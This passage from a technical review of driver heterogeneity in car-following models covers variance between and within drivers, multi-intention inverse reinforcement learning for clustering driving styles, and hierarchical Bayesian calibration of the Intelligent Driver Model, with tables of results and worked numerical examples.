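Between-driver variation is thus about six times as large as within-driver variation for gaps, but smaller for speeds. A second car-following model gave similar ratios, 4.7 for gaps and 0.7 for speeds. Kurtc and Treiber attribute the difference between gaps and speeds to congested traffic, where the cars ahead largely determine a driver's speed but the driver is free to choose the gap. A cautious and a bold driver in the same queue travel at nearly the same speed.

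The ratio for gaps is probably too high. In the platoon simulation, only the first car follows a real leader. The others follow simulated cars, so an error near the front carries over to the cars behind, and the total error would grow even if all five drivers were identical. The separate fits also adjust five parameters to a short recording, and Kurtc and Treiber measure the remaining error on that same recording, so the parameters fit some of the driver's inconsistency and the remaining error understates it.

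Repeating the same drive avoids both problems. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) analyses an experiment in which 11 people each followed an automated car through the same programme of accelerating, cruising, braking and stopping up to 12 times, for 109 runs in total. Differences between drivers accounted for 75.3% of the residual variance, and differences between runs by the same driver for 24.7%. Everyone drove the same pair of vehicles at the same site, so neither the car nor the traffic explains the differences. This is the cleanest of the measurements, although it covers only 11 people and one speed programme.

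*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of more people, but in a driving simulator. The 63 participants, recruited among university students, drove a virtual motorway up to four times with different shares of automated trucks in the traffic. Differences between drivers accounted for 52–77% of the variance in the main outcomes, which included time spent at short gaps, travel time and reported workload.

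The experiment also shows how a change in the situation can look like a change in the driver. As the share of trucks rose from 20% to 80%, the share of following time that participants spent less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. This happened because they kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars, and they were behind a truck 48% of the time instead of 8%. Their gaps behind each type of vehicle stayed the same, so they had not become more cautious.

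### Drivers who vary more than others

Some drivers also vary more than others in their own behavior. According to the summary in *MetaFollower* (2024), Ossen and Hoogendoorn's 2011 study of a large set of recorded trajectories found significant differences among car drivers and between car and truck drivers, and the truck drivers behaved more consistently. Sazara and colleagues report that Ossen and Hoogendoorn's earlier work with Gorte, in 2007, found that the performance of the more complex car-following models depends on the driver. If so, drivers may differ in which formula suits them as well as in their parameter values, and using the same formula for everyone would miss part of the difference, even with parameters fitted to each driver.

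*Characterizing driver heterogeneity within stochastic traffic simulation* (2021) reports a similar pattern among people who drove the same vehicle. Using the same vehicle matters because how a car is built can also affect its consistency. The study measured each driver's variation by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the driver's distribution. Most of the drivers with a mild style varied little, and the four who varied most had normal or dynamic styles.

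Taylor and colleagues (2015) looked at changes within a single trip. They used dynamic time warping, which lines up two curves by stretching or compressing one of them in places. Lining up a follower's movements with the leader's shows how long the follower took to respond at each moment. *Calibrating Car-Following Models via Bayesian Dynamic Regression* (Zhang, Wang and Sun, 2023) cites their work to support the point that one driver's style varies.

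*Driver Identification through Stochastic Multi-State Car-Following Modeling* (2020) describes how researchers used this method to estimate a response time and a jam spacing (the spacing a driver keeps in stationary traffic) that change during a trip, and examined how they depend on the situation. A conventional fit to the same trip would give one average value for each.

Even a person's usual style can change. In *Learning to Car-Follow Using an Inertia-Oriented Driving Technique*, Mattas, Lucas-Alba and colleagues (2025) had 12 drivers follow a car that kept changing speed on a closed circuit. The drivers did this before and after a course that taught them to keep a steady speed instead of a constant distance. After the course, they accelerated and braked significantly less, and their speed varied less. Practice on the circuit may explain some of the change, but the result suggests that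 parameters fitted to a driver can go out of date.

### Why the estimates disagree

Several other researchers emphasize within-driver variation. Sazara and colleagues report that Wagner (2012) traced fluctuations in headway to randomness within the driver, and *A Driving Regime-Embedded Deep Learning Framework for Modeling Intra-Driver Heterogeneity* cites a similar finding. Chen and colleagues mention a 2018 experiment by Huang and colleagues in which the same driver behaved quite differently from one run to the next.

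These findings are compatible with a between-driver share of 75%. Fluctuations are movements around a driver's own average, so they exclude lasting differences between drivers. A driver's headway can fluctuate a great deal while its average still differs clearly from other drivers' averages.

The estimated share of variation that lies between drivers also depends on the length and number of recordings. Suppose drivers' long-run average headways have a standard deviation of 0.3 s, each driver's average shifts from trip to trip with a standard deviation of 0.2 s, and headway fluctuates within a trip with a standard deviation of 0.2 s. The variances are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.04 s², so lasting differences between drivers make up 53% of the total variance. But with only one trip per driver, an analyst can't tell whether a short headway is the driver's habit or the result of being late that day. The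 trip-to-trip variance then counts as a difference between drivers, and the between-driver share appears to be 76%.

The NGSIM data have this problem because each car passes the cameras once. Chen and colleagues' simulator data have it to a lesser degree, because participants typically completed all four drives within about 46 minutes, so a person who was tired that day was probably tired in all of them. The Shanghai periods came from everyday trips, so a driver's state could change more between them. The rough estimate of 45% from that study is lower than the shares in the other two experiments with repeated drives, but the comparison is only suggestive because the Shanghai estimate also counts the IDM's faults as within-driver variation.

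The fitting method can affect parameter estimates as much as who was driving. Kesting and Treiber (2008), using their preferred error measure, estimated desired headways of 1.12, 1.43 and 1.30 s for the three Stuttgart drivers. In *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models*, Treiber and Kesting (2013) fitted the third driver's recording again. They got a headway of 1.02 s when they compared the model's acceleration with the driver's at each instant. When they simulated the whole trajectory and compared the gaps, they got 1.20 or 1.27 s, depending on how they weighted large and small gaps. Across the two papers, the estimates for this recording range from 1.02 to 1.39 s, a wider range than the 1.12 to 1.43 s across the three drivers.

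Treiber and Kesting consider simulating whole trajectories more reliable than fitting each instant separately, partly because acceleration data are noisy. The errors at nearby instants are also related. A driver who brakes harder than the model predicts at one moment probably still does so half a second later. Zhang, Wang and Sun warn that treating such errors as independent biases the fitted parameters.

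Finally, the recorded situations limit what a fit can reveal. Two of the Stuttgart drivers were stuck in dense traffic and never approached their desired speed. For both, the fitted desired speed was about 250 km/h, the highest value that Kesting and Treiber allowed. The third driver had a short stretch of open road, and the fitted value was 58 km/h. Someone comparing these numbers would mistake a difference in traffic for a huge difference between drivers.

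A brief change in behaviour can also distort a fit. One driver in the NGSIM data let the gap shrink while speeding up, probably to prepare for a lane change. Treiber and Kesting found that fitting the IDM to those seconds would give a negative desired headway. Kurtc and Treiber got some negative headways in their highway study, and they suggest that these drivers, who look extremely aggressive from their fitted parameters, had tried to change lanes and failed.

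### What separate parameters leave out

Giving each driver separate parameters accounts only for variation between drivers. In the experiment with repeated runs, the automated car ahead drove almost identically each time, so a deterministic model would predict nearly the same trajectory for all of a driver's runs, even with perfect parameters for that driver. It would miss the quarter of the variance that lies within drivers.

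More recordings of each driver would make the parameters more precise but would not reduce the Shanghai models' error, which was 19% on both the data used for the fit and new data. Treiber and Kesting note that most researchers who calibrate car-following models cannot get the error below about 20%, whichever model they use. Some of that error probably comes from a fault that the models share, but some must come from drivers' inconsistency.

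Adding random noise to a pooled model has the opposite weakness, because each simulated driver would wander between cautious and bold driving. The noise also has to be correlated over time. In the repeated runs, the difference between a driver's acceleration and the IDM's prediction had a correlation of 0.57 with its value five seconds later. A model of both kinds of variation therefore needs parameters that differ between drivers, and deviations that last for several seconds and are larger for some drivers than for others.

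## Can a model learn a separate cost function for each kind of driver?

Fitting separate parameters for every driver takes a lot of data on each one, and roadside cameras often record a car for only a minute. A compromise is to assume that there are a few kinds of driver and learn one cost function for each kind, so that each fit can use many people's recordings. But the recordings aren't labeled by kind of driver, so the model has to group the trajectories while it is still learning the cost functions that would distinguish the groups.

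### Sorting trajectories by the cost that explains them

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, dealt with this circular problem using expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method that alternates between two steps. The modeller chooses the number of groups $K$ and gives each group random weights to start with. The first step computes the probability $z_{ij}$ that trajectory $\xi_i$ belongs to group $j$:

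$$z_{ij} = \frac{\rho_j\,P(\xi_i \mid w_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_k\,P(\xi_i \mid w_k)}.$$

Here $\rho_j$ is the share of all trajectories that the model currently puts in group $j$, and $P(\xi_i \mid w_j)$ is how probable trajectory $i$ would be for a driver with that group's weights. The second step updates the shares and refits each group's weights by ordinary IRL, with trajectory $i$ counting in proportion to $z_{ij}$. Then the first step runs again with the new weights.

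In the earlier merging example, half the drivers are bold and go first with probability 0.88, while the other half go first with probability 0.12. Given these probabilities, a driver who goes first in three of four merges has a 98% chance of being bold. But the model must first estimate the probabilities, and it can't do that if each recording contains one merge and all the merges are alike. From such data, the model can learn only that half the cars went first, which one group of indifferent drivers explains as well as two groups with opposite preferences. The model can therefore separate the groups only if each recording contains several decisions.

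Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the method in a simple highway simulator, with a reward that depended on speed, collisions and leaving the road. One person acted out four kinds of driver, including a safe driver, a student who avoids collisions but doesn't mind going off the road, and a "nasty" driver who hits every car. The learner then watched a new recording of the student driver and had to drive in a way that driver would value. It did much better using the groups than using one fit to all the recordings, and also better than when it learned from the new recording alone. The test directly compares the method with a pooled model, but the driving styles are far more extreme than those on real roads.

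To act on a new trajectory, the method computes the probability that it belongs to each group and averages the groups' reward functions, weighted by those probabilities. This is the right choice for a learner maximizing expected reward, but using it for prediction would again model an average driver. If a merging driver is equally likely to be bold or cautious, the averaged weights describe someone with no preference, even though the driver certainly has one. A forecaster should keep the groups' predictions separate and attach a probability to each.

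### How many kinds of driver are there?

EM needs the number of groups in advance. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, infer this number from the data with a Dirichlet process mixture. A trajectory's prior chance of joining an existing group is proportional to the group's size, and its prior chance of starting a new group is proportional to a constant $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$ and two groups of six and three trajectories, the next trajectory has a 60% chance of joining the first group, a 30% chance of joining the second and a 10% chance of starting a new one. The model then weights these chances by how well each group's reward function explains the trajectory, so a trajectory that fits no existing group can start a new one.

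Choi and Kim compared the two methods on another simulated highway with three artificial drivers. Two drove fast and avoided collisions, one preferring the left lane and the other the right. The third drove slowly and tried to hit other cars. Each driver supplied three short trajectories, and Choi and Kim ran the experiment ten times. The loss in the table is how much reward a driver would lose, measured by the driver's true reward function, by driving according to the learned one.

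| Method | Groups found | Loss, training trajectories | Loss, new trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fit to each trajectory | – | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| EM, at most 3 groups | 2.2 | 4.53 | 4.14 |
| EM, at most 6 groups | 3.1 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process | 3.3 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Surprisingly, EM with the true number of groups (second row) did far worse than not grouping drivers at all. It ended with 2.2 groups on average, so it must often have put different drivers together, and a cost function fitted to both a driver who avoids collisions and one who seeks them suits neither. Choi and Kim attribute the failure to local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. Allowing six groups made it easier for the procedure to escape them. The table has no row for a single pooled reward function, so it shows how much bad grouping hurts but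 not how much grouping improves on one average.

Grouping drivers did not always help. In a grid-world test with very few trajectories per driver, both methods grouped the drivers poorly and did about as well as separate fits. They outperformed separate fits only as the amount of data grew.

Local optima are hard to detect with real drivers. In *LiMIIRL*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) ran EM on 100 random grid worlds, each with three hidden reward functions. They compared random starting weights with starting weights obtained by first sorting the trajectories by their features. Both explained held-out trajectories about equally well, with an average negative log-likelihood of 20.1 for the random start and 19.7 for the sorted one (lower is better). But the loss from using the wrong rewards was 6.8 with the random start and 3.7 with the sorted one. Snoswell and colleagues could measure this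 loss because they knew the true reward functions. Someone who studies recorded traffic has only the likelihood, and would have little reason to prefer the better set of costs.

### Sorting by features instead

Most methods of this family work only when the world has a limited number of discrete states, as *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) notes in its review, but a car's position and speed vary continuously. Sun and colleagues therefore replaced the alternation with a simpler sequence, sorting first and then IRL.

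The method first computes the features of every recorded trajectory, so that each trajectory becomes a point with one coordinate per feature. One version then fits a Gaussian mixture to these points, which describes them as a few overlapping bell-shaped clouds, and learns one cost function from the trajectories in each cloud. The other version learns a separate cost function from each trajectory and stores them all.

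To predict how a new driver will move, the program computes the features of her recent motion. The first version finds the cloud that most probably contains those features and uses its cost function. The second finds the $k$ demonstrations with the nearest features and averages their weights, giving closer ones more weight in the average. Either way, the program then plans the lowest-cost trajectory. It repeats the inference at each time step, so the cost function can change if the driver starts to behave differently.

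The method rests on an assumption that Sun and colleagues state openly, which is that trajectories with similar features come from similar cost functions.

In the simulation described earlier, the assumption holds almost by construction, because the cost functions differ only in the ratio of two weights. Sun and colleagues drew that ratio from one of two bell curves, the first with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the second with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1. There were therefore two groups, but even a correct grouping averages over the differences inside each group, and the error with two cost functions was three times the error with the nearest demonstration.

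### Roundabouts

The real data came from drone recordings of a German and an American roundabout. Sun and colleagues picked 270 trajectories of drivers who had little interaction with other traffic, trained on 210 of them and held out the other 60. The cost function had three features: squared deviation from a desired speed, squared acceleration, and squared jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

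| | One cost function | Groups | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, mean error | 0.056 m | 0.0098 m (2 groups) | 0.0032 m (1 neighbour) |
| Roundabouts, mean error | 9.91 m | 8.67 m (3 groups) | 6.46 m (19 neighbours) |
| Reduction in simulation | – | 83% | 94% |
| Reduction in roundabouts | – | 13% | 35% |

Several cost functions helped in both cases, but much less with people. An average error of 6.46 m is still longer than a car. As in the simulation, the single-cost model was also at a disadvantage because it did not use the driver's recent motion to adjust its weights.

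Part of the remaining error may come from the desired speed, which the program calculates from the curve of the road with the same formula for every driver. The formula assumes that drivers want a sideways acceleration of 1.8 m/s², which gives 5.2 m/s on a curve with a radius of 15 m. A driver comfortable with 3 m/s² would want 6.7 m/s, but the model can only represent her as caring less about the desired speed. Her predicted speed would then depend less on the curve, but it would not reliably be higher. Ozkan and Ma avoided a similar problem by giving each driver a separate headway.

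Sun and colleagues also ran two studies with the same ten students, who all had technical backgrounds in automated driving. In the first, the students watched 60 videos, shown with speed profiles, of driving generated by the three groups' cost functions. They said whether the driver was tracking a desired speed, minimising acceleration or showing no preference. Their answers matched the groups well, so people can tell apart the driving that the three cost functions produce. This doesn't show that the recorded drivers had those preferences, because the students were judging the model's driving and chose from answers that mirrored the model's features.

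The second study tested accuracy more directly. The students saw a real trajectory beside two simulated ones, one from the single cost function and one from a model with several, and chose the better imitation. They did this 60 times for the groups and 60 times for the nearest neighbours. Sun and colleagues report that the students favoured both models over the single cost function, which agrees with the position errors.

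### Why nineteen neighbours beat one

In the simulation, the error was lowest with the single nearest demonstration and grew with every neighbour added. But in the roundabouts, the error fell as $k$ increased, and averaging 19 demonstrations, 9% of the training set, gave the best result. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to measurement noise and the small number of recordings.

A rough formula makes the trade-off clear. Suppose a weight estimated from one demonstration has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the true weights of the $k$ nearest neighbours differ on average by $b_k$ from the new driver's. The mean squared error of their average is about

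$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + b_k^2.$$

The simulated trajectories had no noise, so $\sigma$ was practically zero and extra neighbours could only add bias. With real drivers, $\sigma$ is large. If it were 0.5, averaging 19 neighbours would reduce the random error to 0.11. Even with a bias of 0.2, the total error would be about 0.23, less than half the error from a single demonstration.

A cost function learned from one short recording is so noisy that averaging it with 18 others improves the prediction, but averaging over everybody makes it worse again. The best amount of averaging lies between these extremes and depends on how much data there is. The value 19 itself is not very reliable, since Sun and colleagues split the data only into a training and a test set and report 19 because it had the lowest error. This suggests that they chose it on the test trajectories, in which case the reported error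 of 6.46 m is somewhat too low.

### Aggressive, normal and cautious

HAD-Gen, the scenario generator by Wang and colleagues, uses groups with familiar names. Its data are drone recordings of about 10,000 vehicles on a highway. At each moment, a car's headway and its closing speed relative to the gap place it at low, medium or high risk. The program computes how much of the time each vehicle spends at each level and sorts the vehicles into three clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns every point to the nearest of $k$ cluster centres. Maximum-entropy IRL then learns a reward function with ten features for each cluster. These are four of the weights, with positive numbers for what the driver supposedly likes:

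| | Cautious | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 2,297 | 7,776 | 7 |
| Speed | −2.86 | −1.36 | −4.41 |
| Headway to the car ahead | 0.17 | −0.52 | −1.30 |
| Lateral acceleration | 2.90 | 4.49 | 10.10 |
| Jerk | −2.82 | −3.28 | 6.19 |

The headway weights follow the expected order, with the aggressive drivers preferring the shortest gaps. Other weights are harder to believe, because they imply that all three groups like lateral acceleration and that the aggressive drivers dislike speed the most. The aggressive group had only seven vehicles, so its weights may reflect little more than the peculiarities of seven trips.

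The learned preference for lateral acceleration could come from the method. HAD-Gen compares each real trajectory with smooth computer-generated candidates, but real cars wobble. If the recordings contain more sideways movement than the candidates, feature matching will reward it. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the same mismatch for jerk and addresses it by first replacing each human trajectory with a smooth curve.

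Wang and colleagues criticize averaging but never test one reward function shared by all drivers. In their main result, the normal policy reached the end of the road section without crashing or leaving the road in 91% of cases, compared with at most 63% for the competing methods. But they split every competing method into the same three styles, so the comparison doesn't show whether splitting helps. The improvement comes mostly from the training. With the same three rewards, the normal policy succeeded in 64% of cases when their method trained one car at a time among replayed recordings, and in 91% when all the cars learned together.

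The three policies drive differently, with the aggressive one producing shorter headways and a wider spread of speeds. When the policies were mixed in the same proportions as the driver groups in each recording, the simulated distributions of headway, gap and closing speed were close to the real ones, but the most common speed was about 40 m/s instead of 35 m/s. Only one vehicle in 1,400 was in the aggressive group, so this comparison hardly involves the aggressive policy. There was also no version with a single reward for all drivers, so we can't tell whether using separate groups made the traffic more realistic.

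### One cost function per driver

At the far end of the scale, each driver is a group of one. The freeway study by Huang, Wu and Lv, *Driving Behavior Modeling*, does include the comparison that HAD-Gen lacks. For 100 vehicles, half of which changed lanes, it learned separate weights from 35 five-second clips and tested them on 15 others. It also fitted a general reward function to 150 clips from 20 vehicles. The error is the distance, after five seconds, between where the car really was and the closest of the model's three most probable trajectories:

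| Model | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Driver-specific rewards | 2.07 m |
| One general reward | 2.68 m |
| Fixed rules (IDM with a lane-change rule) | 4.50 m |
| Constant velocity | 4.99 m |

Separate rewards lower the error by 23%. Replacing fixed rules with any learned reward lowers it more, which fits the earlier evidence that people care about many of the same things.

The 23% is probably too high, because a vehicle's test clips overlap heavily with its training clips. In a 60-second pass, evenly spaced clips would start about 1.1 seconds apart, so neighbouring clips share nearly four of their five seconds. With 35 of the 50 clips chosen at random for training, more than nine in ten test clips have a direct neighbour in the training set. The driver-specific model is therefore tested mostly on driving it was trained on, while the general model was trained on no clips from at least 80 of the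 100 test vehicles. A fairer test would fit the weights on the first half of a drive and predict the second half or, better, a drive on another day.

Even then, one minute of data from one road would reflect both the driver's own style and the traffic around her, as the freeway data in the previous section does.

The personal rewards were also more sensitive to errors elsewhere in the model. In the main test, the program used the surrounding cars' recorded movements unless the driver's own car got in their way. When it had to forecast those movements instead, the error with personal rewards rose by 12%, to 2.32 m, while the error with the general reward rose by less than 2%, to 2.72 m. Personal rewards still gave the smaller error, but their advantage shrank by a third, and an automated car would also have to forecast how other cars move.

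### Do the members of a group share a cost?

Sun and colleagues criticise Nikolaidis and colleagues' 2015 study of people working with robots because it sorted demonstrations by one set of features and learned rewards with another. This procedure does not ensure that the members of a group have the same reward function. The criticism applies equally to HAD-Gen, which sorts by time spent at each risk level and learns weights for ten other quantities. It also applies in part to Sun and colleagues' own method, even though it uses the same features for both steps.

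Sorting drivers by behaviour can fail to group them by cost function, because the features of their behaviour depend on the situation as well as on the driver. Suppose that a merging driver's log-odds of going first are her dislike of waiting multiplied by the length of the wait. Anna has a weight of 0.4 per second and typically faces a wait of 5 seconds. Ben has a weight of 0.2 and faces 10 seconds. Both have log-odds of 2 and go first 88% of the time, so sorting by behaviour puts them together, although Anna dislikes waiting twice as much. Clara has the same cost function as Anna but faces 10-second waits, so she goes first 98% of the time and may be put in a different group.

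EM can in principle avoid this mistake, because it evaluates each trajectory's probability given the options the driver had. A weight of 0.4 would explain Anna's and Clara's choices equally well. Sorting by features is safest when all drivers face nearly the same situation. Sun and colleagues came closer to this by leaving out trajectories with much interaction and adjusting the desired speed to the curve. HAD-Gen has no such safeguards. Everyone's headway gets shorter in dense traffic, so a vehicle's "style" may partly reflect how busy the road was.

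Snoswell and colleagues showed that sorting by features comes close to a solution that EM would accept when the typical trajectories of each kind of driver form compact clusters with clear gaps between them. Real trips may not meet this condition. In their experiment with taxi traces from Porto, they describe it as "substantially violated", and one way of starting EM from the clusters was no faster than a random start. The fitted model could still be interpreted. Between 85% and 90% of the drivers appeared to share a preference for roads with higher speed limits, while the rest differed in the districts and road types they favoured. This looks more like one large majority with a few variations than several distinct kinds of driver.

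Some trajectories fit more than one group. For example, a driver's trajectory alone on a straight road shows little about how she treats other people. *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations* (Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman, 2022) defines a version of the problem in which several intentions can share the same demonstrations. EM already allows for this by giving each trajectory a probability of belonging to each group, whereas methods such as k-means assign each trajectory to one group and discard the uncertainty.

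Groups can also differ in how consistently they act on their preferences. Two drivers may want the same gap, but one may keep it more steadily. *TRAIL-IRL* (2026) uses mixtures that combine different rewards with different noise levels, so an erratic driver need not be treated as having different preferences. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) learns weights for each group, along with constraints that all groups share, such as speed limits.

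A group can also represent how the same person drives in a particular situation or mood. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues introduced their method with the example of a driver who heads safely to the store one day and rushes to work on another. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of someone in the right-hand lane of a freeway who drives differently before, during and after another lane joins. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes models that learn one objective per scenario and switch between them. In Choi and Kim's test with a video game, the Dirichlet process split one player's three games between two groups. If each trajectory comes from a different car, we can't tell from the data whether three groups are three kinds of driver or one kind in three moods.

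### Every group has an average of its own

Even if every driver is sorted into the right group, a few groups lose part of the variation when drivers differ by degrees. If preferred headways follow a bell curve, the best division into two groups accounts for 64% of the variance between drivers, three groups for 81%, and four for 88%. If the standard deviation between drivers is 0.3 s, three groups would leave a standard deviation of about 0.13 s within groups. That is good enough for many purposes, which is a fair argument for using groups.

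Sorting real drivers is less precise because the recordings are short. In the example from the previous section, lasting differences between drivers made up 53% of the variance in a single headway reading, and the rest came from day-to-day changes in each driver and fluctuations within the trip. Three groups formed from one such reading per driver would account for only 43% of the lasting differences. A cautious driver who was late that morning would be placed in the bold group and pull its average towards her own.

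Finding three clusters is also poor evidence that there are three kinds of driver. K-means set to find three clusters will divide even a single bell curve into three. Methods that select the number of clusters automatically can also use several to approximate one skewed distribution. The labels then describe regions of a continuous range, and two drivers on either side of a boundary can be more similar to each other than to the averages of their own groups. Drawing each driver's weights from a continuous population distribution avoids these boundaries but requires an assumption about the distribution's shape.

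## How can a model learn about the population and each driver at once?

A hierarchical model gives each driver separate parameters but assumes that all drivers' parameters come from one population distribution, such as a bell curve. It estimates the distribution and the drivers' parameters together, from the same recordings. This is a compromise between a pooled fit, which ignores the differences between drivers, and individual fits, which don't use one driver's recording to learn about another.

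### How far to trust one recording

Suppose drivers' preferred time headways follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.2 s and a standard deviation of 0.3 s. A short recording of one driver gives a raw estimate of 2.0 s for their preferred headway, with a random error of 0.4 s.

Few drivers prefer a headway that long, since it is almost three standard deviations above the mean. Errors of 0.4 s are common, however. The driver therefore probably keeps a somewhat longer headway than most people, and the error probably went in the same direction. The best estimate moves the raw value towards the population mean:

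$$\hat h = 1.2 + \frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2 + 0.4^2}\,(2.0 - 1.2) \approx 1.49\ \text{s}.$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage. The fraction, here 0.36, is the share of the variation in raw estimates that comes from real differences between drivers. It rises with more data. If four independent recordings of the driver averaged 2.0 s, the error would halve to 0.2 s and the estimate would be 1.75 s. With sixteen recordings and the same average, the estimate would be 1.92 s.

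| Fit | Typical error for a driver | Spread of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled (1.2 s for everyone) | 0.30 s | 0 |
| Individual | 0.40 s | 0.50 s |
| Hierarchical | 0.24 s | 0.18 s |

With so little data, fitting each driver separately is less accurate than using the average for everyone. The errors also add to the real differences between drivers, so the fitted headways have a spread of 0.5 s instead of the true 0.3 s. About 1% of these drivers prefer a headway below 0.5 s, but a simulation that took its drivers from the individual fits would give 8% of them such a headway.

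The hierarchical estimates, by contrast, vary too little to be treated as the drivers' true values. Their spread is only 0.18 s, so a simulation built on them would contain almost no headways below 0.5 s. A modeller can simulate realistic traffic by instead drawing new drivers from the estimated population distribution, which has the right spread.

The model must also estimate the 0.3 s from the recordings. In this simple case, it could subtract the error variance, 0.16 s², from the variance of the raw estimates, 0.25 s². That leaves a variance of 0.09 s² between drivers, and its square root is 0.3 s. This method requires a good estimate of the error variance, which is hard to get from one recording per driver.

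Shrinkage improves accuracy on average but not for every driver. Someone who actually prefers 2.0 s will usually get an estimate near 1.5 s, and an individual fit would be more accurate. In this example, individual fits would do better for the roughly 5% of drivers who differ from the mean by more than 0.58 s, and these may be the drivers a safety engineer cares about.

The assumed shape of the population also affects the simulated drivers. If drivers fall into two distinct groups, as in the earlier example with headways of 0.8 and 2.0 s, a single bell curve would again put many simulated drivers in the gap between the groups.

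### Two levels for the Intelligent Driver Model

Zhang and Sun wrote out a hierarchical version of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Each driver $d$ has a separate set of the five IDM parameters, $\theta_d$. The lower level adds a random error to the IDM's acceleration at each time $t$:

$$a_{d,t} = a_{\text{IDM}}(s_{d,t},\, v_{d,t},\, \Delta v_{d,t};\ \theta_d) + \varepsilon_{d,t}, \qquad \varepsilon_{d,t} \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma_d^2).$$

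The upper level describes how drivers differ:

$$\ln \theta_d \sim \mathcal N(\ln\theta,\ \Sigma).$$

Here $\theta$ contains the parameters of a typical driver. The matrix $\Sigma$ contains the variance of each parameter across drivers and the correlation between each pair. If $\Sigma$ is zero, every driver has the same parameters and the model is pooled. If it is extremely large, the population provides almost no information about any one driver, and the model behaves like a set of individual fits.

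Using logarithms keeps the parameters positive and expresses differences between drivers as ratios. If the typical headway is 1.2 s and the logarithm of headway has a standard deviation of 0.25 across drivers, about two thirds of drivers have a headway between 0.93 and 1.54 s.

Zhang and Sun fit both levels with Bayesian statistics. They start with a prior, a distribution that describes which parameter values are plausible before they see the data, and centre the prior for the typical driver on the recommended IDM values. Combining the prior with the recordings gives the posterior, which describes which values are plausible afterwards. They then draw thousands of parameter sets from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo.

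### 54 drivers of one vehicle

Abodo, Berthaume and colleagues (2019), in *Strengthening the Case for a Bayesian Approach to Car-following Model Calibration*, compared the three kinds of fit on data from the Volpe Center, a US Department of Transportation research centre that had studied everyday driving. The data contained 207 car-following episodes by 54 people who drove the same vehicle, so differences between cars did not affect the comparison. Drivers averaged fewer than four episodes each, and some had only one.

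They repeated each fit with three priors, whose standard deviations were 1, 10 and 100. The smallest holds the parameters closest to their starting values. These are the root-mean-square errors:

| Fit | Prior 1 (tightest) | Prior 10 | Prior 100 (loosest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.184 | 0.159 | 0.153 |
| Hierarchical | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.149 |
| Individual | 0.186 | 0.159 | 0.155 |

The hierarchical fit had the lowest error every time, but its lead over the pooled fit shrank from 17% with the tightest prior to 2% with the loosest. The pooled fit with the loosest prior did about as well as the hierarchical fit with the tightest, so most of the apparent advantage depends on the prior. But the hierarchical fit was much less sensitive to the prior. Its error changed by 2% between the tightest and loosest priors, compared with 17% for the other two fits.

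These are calibration errors, measured on the same episodes that Abodo and colleagues used for fitting. Individual fits should therefore do at least as well as a pooled fit, because each driver's parameters could always be set to the pooled values. They did slightly worse with two of the three priors, probably because drivers with only one or two episodes have too little data to move their parameters away from the prior.

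Abodo and colleagues did not test the fits on held-out episodes, explaining that some drivers had only one episode. A hierarchical model could still have forecast such a driver's episode from the population distribution, and comparing that forecast with the actual episode would have been a good test of the model's main advantage.

Their own comparison with another fitting method shows why calibration error is not enough to judge a fit. A genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate solutions by mixing and mutating them, reached an error of 0.119, lower than any of the Bayesian fits. But in every such result, at least one parameter was implausibly large. Zhang and Sun point out that Abodo and colleagues' Bayesian fits also had implausible parameters, since some samples were negative, which makes no sense for a headway or a desired speed. Zhang and Sun therefore work with the parameters'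 logarithms.

The differences under loose priors may also be small because the model forecast the next acceleration from the driver's actual gap and speed at each moment. Lasting differences between drivers show up much more clearly in the gaps they keep, as Kurtc and Treiber's comparison of gap and speed errors suggested.

### Cars and trucks on German motorways

Zhang and Sun used the HighD data, which are drone recordings of German motorways. They randomly chose 20 pairs in which one vehicle followed another for at least 50 seconds. The follower was a car in ten pairs and a truck in the other ten.

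A pooled model treats differences between drivers as random error, which makes the fitted error larger. The fitted error was 0.31 m/s² in a pooled fit to the cars and 0.28 m/s² in a pooled fit to the trucks, but the typical error was 0.20 m/s² in the hierarchical fit to all 20 vehicles. For the cars, giving each driver separate parameters removed more than half of the pooled model's error variance.

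Part of this drop may come from the priors, because the hierarchical fit used one that strongly favoured small errors and the pooled fit used a different one. However, individual fits to two of the drivers had even smaller errors, 0.16 and 0.18 m/s², so the direction of the result is believable. Individual fits do also absorb some of a driver's inconsistency.

### Errors that last for seconds

So far the model treats each error as independent of the one before, although real errors last for several seconds. Zhang and Sun give several possible reasons, including reaction delays and information missing from the model, such as the leader's brake lights. Zhang, Wang and Sun likewise attribute these lasting errors to formulas that use only data from the most recent moment.

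Zhang and Sun replaced the independent errors with a Gaussian process, a way of drawing whole random curves instead of separate random numbers. The correlation between two errors depends on the time between them:

$$\text{corr}(\varepsilon_t, \varepsilon_{t'}) = \exp\left(-\frac{(t-t')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The length scale $\ell$ sets how long a deviation lasts. The fitted values were about 1.4 to 1.6 s. Deviations one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, and after about five seconds the correlation is practically zero.

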